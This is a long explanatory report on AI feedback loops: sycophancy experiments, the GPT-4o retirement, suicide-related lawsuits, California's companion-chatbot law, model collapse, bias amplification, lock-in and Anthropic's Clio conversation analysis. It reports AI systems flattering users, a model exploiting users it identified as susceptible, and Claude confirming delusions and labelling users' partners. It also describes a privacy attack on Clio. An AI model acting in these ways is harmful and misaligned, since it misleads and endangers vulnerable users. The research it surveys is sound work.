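Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. Yet people rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher and were more willing to use the same AI again. A developer that relied on these ratings would conclude that the supportive version was better.

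The study had no neutral version for comparison, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The differences could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic, and not only from flattery making them less so. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault in the real disputes, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The researchers also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they did later.

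*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which gave several perspectives without taking sides. In the paper's longest study, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or were in a control group without one. Users of the sycophantic AI became more inclined to turn to it for advice than users of the neutral one, and were nearly as inclined to turn to it as to close friends and family. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

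The effect was small and appeared in only one of many outcomes, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, so the finding needs replication. But it suggests that people can enjoy every conversation with a chatbot while the chatbot makes something else in their lives a little worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, usually saying that it understood them best and made conversation easy. People who preferred the challenging AI more often cited the objectivity of its advice. A company that gives everyone the most popular personality would therefore be ignoring what many of its users want.

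### Taking GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had built their work around a particular model. Others felt a personal loss, including one who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, 10 August, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work.

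These users missed the ordinary GPT-4o, which many found warmer than its successor. They were not asking for the April update, which had been gone for more than three months.

GPT-4o returned for paying customers and lasted another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates demand, since people who didn't pay could not choose GPT-4o. It also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who still used it.

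One argument for bringing GPT-4o back is that adults should decide for themselves which chatbot suits them. Many users preferred it for practical reasons, such as creative work that went better with it. Some may also have benefited from its warmth. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated users could practise their social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users might grieve its loss as they would a friend's. Removing the model overnight could therefore hurt the people its critics wanted to protect.

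However, people's preference for a chatbot is weak evidence that it is good for them. Participants in both sets of experiments preferred flattering answers, including answers that made them less willing to apologise. OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, so it earned money from any attachment they had formed.

Neither side can settle the matter from the protests alone. Users of popular products often object to sudden changes, and people can be very fond of something without depending on it. To tell fondness from dependence, researchers would need to know whether these users were neglecting other relationships, or were worse off with GPT-4o than with another model. Nobody seems to have measured this for the people who protested, though providers' studies of real conversations give some idea of how common reliance is among users overall.

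Restoring GPT-4o was probably right as a short-term remedy for removing it without notice. Platformer had argued in August that users should get at least several months to move to another model, except where a model risks catastrophic harm. GPT-4o's users got six more months, but OpenAI handled the end less well, announcing the final date only 15 days in advance. It could have set a retirement date when it restored the model and used the time to help people who were struggling to leave.

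The protests also influenced later models. OpenAI says that users' feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. This feedback loop is slower than training on ratings, and people at the company decide how to respond. They still have to judge whether users are asking for a pleasant manner or for constant agreement.

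### Lawsuits over harm to users

Several families blame ChatGPT for much worse harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which means a company can be liable for a defective product even without being careless. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025).

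OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

These points matter, but they don't decide the case. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still say harmful things in between, and someone who is already at risk may be easier to harm. Tesla also warned McGee repeatedly, and the jury still assigned the company a third of the fault. The Raines' case concerns how OpenAI had designed GPT-4o before the April update, which was released two weeks after their son died.

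In February 2026 a California court agreed to coordinate 12 similar lawsuits against OpenAI before one judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated cases by 1 December. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations that turned to suicide in late March. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by late March, so the dispute is no longer confined to that model.

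A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, to which strict product liability would not apply. The families answer that design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another company's chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims in May 2025 about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and it may be hard to separate a chatbot's design from the content of its replies.

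The families would also have to prove that the design contributed to each person's harm. OpenAI's account of the April update could help them show that the company knew about the risk of sycophancy, but it is not evidence that sycophancy caused a particular death.

State governments have instead sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

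Such claims may be easier to prove than the families', because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, without deciding why a particular person died. But they are still allegations, and flattery by itself doesn't prove an intention to manipulate. By OpenAI's account, it misread its test results before the April update, which would be a failure of oversight rather than a plan to make people dependent.

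OpenAI has also defended itself in a private suit over a shooting at Florida State University, which the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged. The company argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Most rulings so far have been procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The case can continue, but the judge did not find that ChatGPT was to blame. As of early December, no court appears to have found OpenAI liable in any of these cases, and the coordinated ones appear to have no firm trial date.

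### California's companion chatbot law

Without waiting for the courts, California passed Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT seems to fit the definition because many people use it for personal support, but whether the law covers it may depend on how courts read that definition.

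The operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

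The right to sue gives users a simpler claim than product liability does, because they can point to a specific duty that the company broke. The law does much less about flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery affected their judgement about equally in both groups. Reminding users that a chatbot is artificial is therefore unlikely to protect them from its flattery.

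Counting referrals has a similar limit. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a report based only on referrals would have made those conversations look successful. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release, which would more directly address the problem OpenAI missed.

### Better questions than thumbs up or down

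A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but not whether they liked its accuracy, its tone or its agreement with them. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied how 32 AI products collect feedback, in a project with the online marketplace eBay. They then had 24 eBay specialists rate some of the designs, and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. They found feedback tools that were hard to locate, used unclear terms and gave people little reason to respond.

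Clearer, more specific questions should help developers learn more from each response. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on particular parts of a system was more useful for training than feedback on the whole answer, and combining several types of feedback worked best. They also cite a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries which found that average scores can hide the preferences of minorities. Developers could therefore examine ratings by group, but they would need to be careful with information about users, because the model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues used such information to find people it could exploit.

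However, a better form can't solve the whole problem. The prototype was tested for whether people could use it, not for whether it led to better models. A user who believes a flattering answer was fair will say so however well a company words the question, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or honest.

One remedy is to have people outside the conversation judge the answer as well. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. Raters can still be fooled, but if a user asks about an argument with his brother, they have less reason than he does to favor an answer that takes his side.

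Asking users again later would provide different information, as OpenAI seemed to recognise when it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But companies also have to ask about more than the chatbot. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, users of the sycophantic AI rated their conversations as more helpful throughout the three weeks. A company that asked only about the chatbot would have missed the decline that appeared when the researchers asked people about their relationships.

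OpenAI could add such questions to its A/B tests by waiting a few weeks and then asking both groups whether they had acted on the advice, how it turned out, and how things were going with the people they had discussed. Many users would not reply, and those who did might not be typical. But the delay would be manageable, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, which leaves time for a three-week test before each release.

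## AI-written text that shapes people and later models

When OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training, people noticed the effects within days. A much slower feedback loop works through text. Developers train models on what people have written, people pick up wording and opinions from those models, and developers train later models on newly published text by people and models. This can happen without anyone planning it, unlike when propagandists plant text for chatbots.

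*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train language models. It estimates that in August 2026, 24% of pages with at least 500 characters contained text that an AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 33% for pages in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was almost 30% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites, and it was highest on small sites that few others link to.

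The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

These figures describe the web, not training data. Developers filter the pages they collect, which lowers the share of AI text, but they also generate training text with AI.

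### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each model trains on the previous model's output. It defines "model collapse" as a gradual process in which successive models lose information about the original data. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

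Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents, and one of them mentions a rare disease. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. On average, one new document will mention the disease, but by chance there may be two or none. The probability of none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, later models can't learn about the disease, because it is absent from their training data. The table shows the probability that a topic has vanished after one, five and ten rounds.

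| Documents that first mention the topic | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 10 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

If researchers repeated this experiment many times, the average number of mentions would stay at one. After ten rounds, the disease would be missing from 84% of the experiments and, on average, about six times too common in the others. An average over all topics can therefore stay stable while individual topics disappear.

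Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text the previous one generated. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text, went from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

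### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new text to everything already collected. For a simple linear model, they proved that replacing the data adds the same amount of error every round, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*² of that amount. The total error is then at most 1.55 times that of the first round after ten rounds, and never exceeds 1.65 times.

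Keeping the old data matters as well as using more text. If developers use more text each time but all of it comes from the latest model, round *i* adds about 1/*i* as much error as the first. After ten rounds, the total is about 2.9 times the first round's error, and it keeps growing slowly without limit.

Experiments with language models of up to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Error on test data rose when synthetic text replaced the earlier text, but not when the two accumulated together. But the "original" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these experiments can't show whether the variety of human writing would survive. In another experiment, models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still generated faces that differed in broad features such as gender, but they seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

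The rare disease example shows why this can happen. If developers keep the one original document, the disease stays in the training data. But if the models never write about it, its share falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11,000 after ten rounds.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, conclude that developers can easily avoid the catastrophic versions but should take the loss of rare cases seriously. That seems right, and it fits the fact that leading models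 have kept improving while AI text has spread.

Later work suggests that the effect of training on AI text depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of such training. It found no sign of degradation when an AI had rephrased existing web text, but textbook-style text written by an AI often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. This may be because rephrasing keeps the unusual facts in the original pages.

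Model collapse also depends on the source of the training text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. It shows that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model learned from stable sources.

Researchers still disagree about how much human text is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data is not enough to prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues got good results with 10% real data, but they tested only one small model over a few rounds.

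### A biased system makes people more biased

Training on AI text would do less damage if people's own writing and judgement stayed independent of AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people's judgement stays independent, using experiments with 1,401 people. In each trial of the main experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

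The first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's went from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying the network.

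For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. Those people chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and participants who worked with their answers did not become significantly more biased.

| Whose answers participants saw | What participants were told | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| The network | AI | 61% |
| The network | A person | 55% |
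| A person | AI | 55% |

Participants also changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with someone they knew was human. AI therefore had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people deferred to it more.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time, which is the best strategy when nothing in the picture helps to predict the label. When the labels were almost all correct but had the same 3-point bias, the network didn't increase the bias. Developers could therefore limit this kind of amplification by collecting more accurate labels.

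In a similar experiment, participants looked at images of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the images. When asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards.

Interaction with AI can improve judgement as well as worsen it. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long any of the effects lasted. They also stopped after the second group of people, without training another network on that group's answers, so the experiment covers only one cycle from people to AI and back to people.

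### Are people starting to talk like chatbots?

People also pick up words from AI. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted podcasts because words in written text may come straight from a chatbot. Their enlarged study covers 824,634 episodes. They estimated how often speakers would have used each word that ChatGPT favours if ChatGPT had not appeared, by combining the usage rates of other words with a similar history.

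In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The rise started around ChatGPT's release and not at any of the earlier dates the researchers tested.

An experiment with 496 people supports a causal link between a chatbot's word choices and people's speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Later, without the chatbot, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. People adopt words from human partners to a comparable degree, but millions of people now talk to the same chatbot.

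After journalists and social media users identified "delve" as a sign of AI writing, its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15% below the estimate, and OpenAI's later models used it less. This is evidence that the loop doesn't always strengthen a habit, since people and developers reacted once they noticed this one. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common.

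*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds moderate, selective changes in unscripted speech, but points out that models may overuse words that were already becoming more popular. It argues that proving what caused these changes would require following people for years and recording how much AI text they each read, how they use AI and how their vocabulary changes.

Changes in written style are easier to find but harder to interpret. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the share of US congressional press releases with an em-dash rose from 15% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. Staff may be using chatbots to write the releases, so their own writing habits may not have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Shared four-word phrases became slightly more common from 2021, before ChatGPT existed,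 and returned to their earlier level in 2026.

Some apparent convergence is a measurement error. Researchers often measure how similar texts are by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings even when their ideas are no closer. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) looked at two technical question-and-answer sites where answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, from 95 to 110 words in one case. The standard method showed a large jump in similarity on both sites, but the jump disappeared after the researchers accounted for length. The study counts 31 papers on convergence that use this kind of method, and their results need rechecking. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws an earlier result about political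 discussion because of the same length effect.

The evidence that people adopt particular words is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that their ideas are converging is much weaker.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and models could reinforce each other's beliefs until a population settles on false ones that later evidence can hardly change.

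In an initial mathematical model, one AI and a group of users estimate an unknown number, each measuring it repeatedly with random errors. The users report their estimates and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports with its own measurements and tells the users the result, which they combine with their own measurements. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes that user's earlier opinion. The user therefore counts the same opinion twice and reports it to the AI with more confidence than is justified.

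The outcome depends on mutual trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With *N* − 1 users, confidence that has gone once around the loop comes back multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if this number is 1 or less, and that nobody's does if it is more than 1.

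For example, if 100 users each give the AI a weight of 0.1 and the AI gives each user 0.09, the number is 0.9, and early mistakes fade. If the AI instead gives each user 0.11, the number is 1.1. After 50 trips around the loop, the confidence from the earliest measurements has grown about 117-fold. New measurements each add only a fixed amount, so they can't match that growth.

With hundreds of millions of users, even tiny weights would seem to pass the threshold, because the AI in the model adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the whole expression would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking works against lock-in, as does knowledge that models gain from sources other than people. The proof shows that lock-in is possible, but not whether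 today's chatbots are above the threshold.

In the second part of the study, a simulation, the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, as well as an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On each of four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, opinions about whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier began on both sides and almost all ended up on one. Opinions converged in repeated runs, but the researchers had told the simulated people to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Real people may be more stubborn and have other sources of information.

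The third part uses WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree and measured how far apart the users' concepts were. They focused on morality, politics and religion, because lock-in would matter most there.

On this measure, diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates for which there was data. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant, and the main one was not.

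Diversity also tended to rise with use among people who used the chatbot less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that newcomers were discovering more uses for it, and that people who found it unhelpful had stopped using it. They leave open how lock-in and this kind of exploration balance out.

The falls in diversity were observed, but their cause is uncertain. A new version may be better at certain jobs and so attract different questions, even if its developer didn't train it on anything users wrote. To test whether the feedback loop is responsible, a developer would have to compare versions trained with and without recent user data. Nobody has yet observed a real population settling on a false belief through this loop.

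Contact with people may also help keep ideas varied. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and others in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Marking, filtering and preserving text

Marking AI text can weaken the loop by letting developers leave it out of training data. To watermark text, a model slightly favours certain words in a pattern that software can recognise. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text detectable by machines, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. But paraphrasing or translating a text can remove a watermark, and people can run open-weight models without one.

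Without marks, developers have to rely on detectors, which work much better in some languages than others. A detector that finds 90% of AI pages in English and wrongly removes 5% of human ones would cut the share of AI pages from 33% to about 5%. Visokay and colleagues found that one detector caught only 15% of AI text in other languages. With the same rate of false alarms, that detector would cut the share of AI pages in those languages only from 17% to about 15%. If the human pages removed by mistake tend to be written in unusual styles, filtering would also make those styles rarer.

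Records of where text came from would be more useful than a label, because the effect of AI text depends on how it was produced. A record could show which model wrote a page, when, and whether the model was rephrasing a human source. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share this information. Companies would need a common format, and website owners would have to preserve the records when they copy or edit a page. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that research on model collapse has not given developers a way to decide whether an unlabelled collection is safe to use.

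Keeping human text from before chatbots is the simplest of these measures, and the accumulation experiments support it well. Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008, so much of this text is already in a public collection. But text from before chatbots can't describe events after 2022, and developers will always need newer text. Some of that will come from people who have picked up words and opinions from AI, and neither a watermark nor a record of origin would reveal this.

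### Who could act

No single company can observe the whole loop. A developer knows what data it trained on but not how its users talk to their friends. Even a website owner who knows who wrote a page doesn't know which models will learn from it. Developers can still do the most, because they choose the training data and can test each model before release.

Developers could give every new version of a model the same open-ended questions and count how many different answers it produces, including rare but correct ones. This would be inexpensive, but they would need to compare answers of similar length to avoid the error in the Stack Exchange studies. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that variety between models also helps limit knowledge collapse, so somebody should compare different companies' models too. A developer that tests only its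 own models could miss that every company's models now give the same answer.

To learn how models affect people, developers could give a new version to a random group of users and compare their writing over several months with other users' writing. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to do this. They also suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for volunteers, which would not require a company's permission.

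Developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent model collapse, since customers would notice a worse model. They have much less reason to prevent people's language or opinions from converging, because the harm falls on the public and users may like the answers that cause it. Governments and research funders therefore have more reason to fund long-term studies of how AI text affects people than to protect companies from bad training data. They could also fund archives of human text, especially in languages that few developers have a commercial reason to preserve.

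## What providers learn from studying millions of conversations

Researchers would have to follow users for years to find out how AI changes people's language and opinions. Chatbot providers already hold part of the evidence because they store users' conversations. People send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, and many users would object if staff tried. Providers therefore have AI models read the conversations and give researchers only the overall patterns.

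The best-documented system for this kind of usage analysis is Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-step process. Suppose a tenant asks Claude for help with a letter about a broken boiler and mentions the landlord's name and the address.

1. A model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wants done. It has instructions to leave out private details, so it might answer "write to a landlord about repairs". Ordinary code extracts simpler features, such as the number of messages.
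2. Software turns each answer into an embedding and groups the answers whose embeddings are close together. The tenant's letter ends up with other complaints about housing.
3. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with legal help in general and work down to disputes over repairs.

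Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations. Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information, including details that could identify a small business or a village of 100 people.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

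Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who break its rules. For this work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. It found a network of accounts that were all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, and the influence campaigns on ChatGPT could not be revealed by a single request either. Staff investigate before banning anyone, which is sensible because automatic misuse detectors make mistakes. Anthropic used Clio to find that its own had wrongly flagged job applicants' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

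### What Clio can leak or miss

Clio's privacy depends on several imperfect filters and has no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They assumed the attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker could learn the target's illness in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack produced an answer, it was almost never wrong.

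The 65% figure probably overstates the danger to users in a typical study. The attack succeeded less often when the collection was larger, and a real attacker's conversations would also have to be in Anthropic's random sample. But the result shows that several filters together can fail, and that the model checking for private information can miss serious leaks.

The protections also limit what researchers can learn. Clio discards small groups of conversations, which removes rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. It can't determine what users intend or what they do after closing the chat. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a kind of behaviour is absent.

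The wording of the question also affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. The model analysing the conversations will report one even when the user only wanted a book recommendation. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", they will get a long list of problems. The model's descriptions also tend to be too strong, such as "uncritical sycophancy" for ordinary agreement. The original accuracy tests covered only topics, so researchers who want to measure users' feelings or the assistant's behaviour have to run their own tests.

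### When users hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study whether talking to Claude can weaken people's control over their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these.

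The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to cause each kind of disempowerment. The rates below are from the summary by Anthropic.

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
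| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

In some severe cases, users believed that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated everyday events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

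Users usually asked for these answers and seldom objected to them. When Claude distorted reality, it tended to do so by agreeing with what the user already believed, or by being too confident about things it could not know, such as another person's feelings. It rarely did so by inventing facts, so a test that checked only whether its facts were right would miss much of the distortion.

About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety. Someone in trouble may have good reasons to talk to a chatbot, so this isn't evidence of harm. But disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with vulnerable users, and in those where users were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

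The risk was concentrated in personal topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health and 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly wants advice about a marriage. A chatbot that people use mostly for company could have a much higher average than Claude even if it answered every question as Claude does.

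### How reliable are the rates?

Two Claude models screened and rated the 1.5 million conversations without anyone reading them. The smaller model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as technical work, and the larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set that people had also rated, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would still meet it.

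Small errors matter a lot when measuring something rare. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion potential in the whole sample. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Some severe cases are also probably missing from the count, since the first model wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed in. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

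The rates also measure potential harm, since a user who asks Claude to write a break-up message might send it, rewrite it or discard it. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs in the same conversation that the user had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and actual action distortion in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion in this sample.

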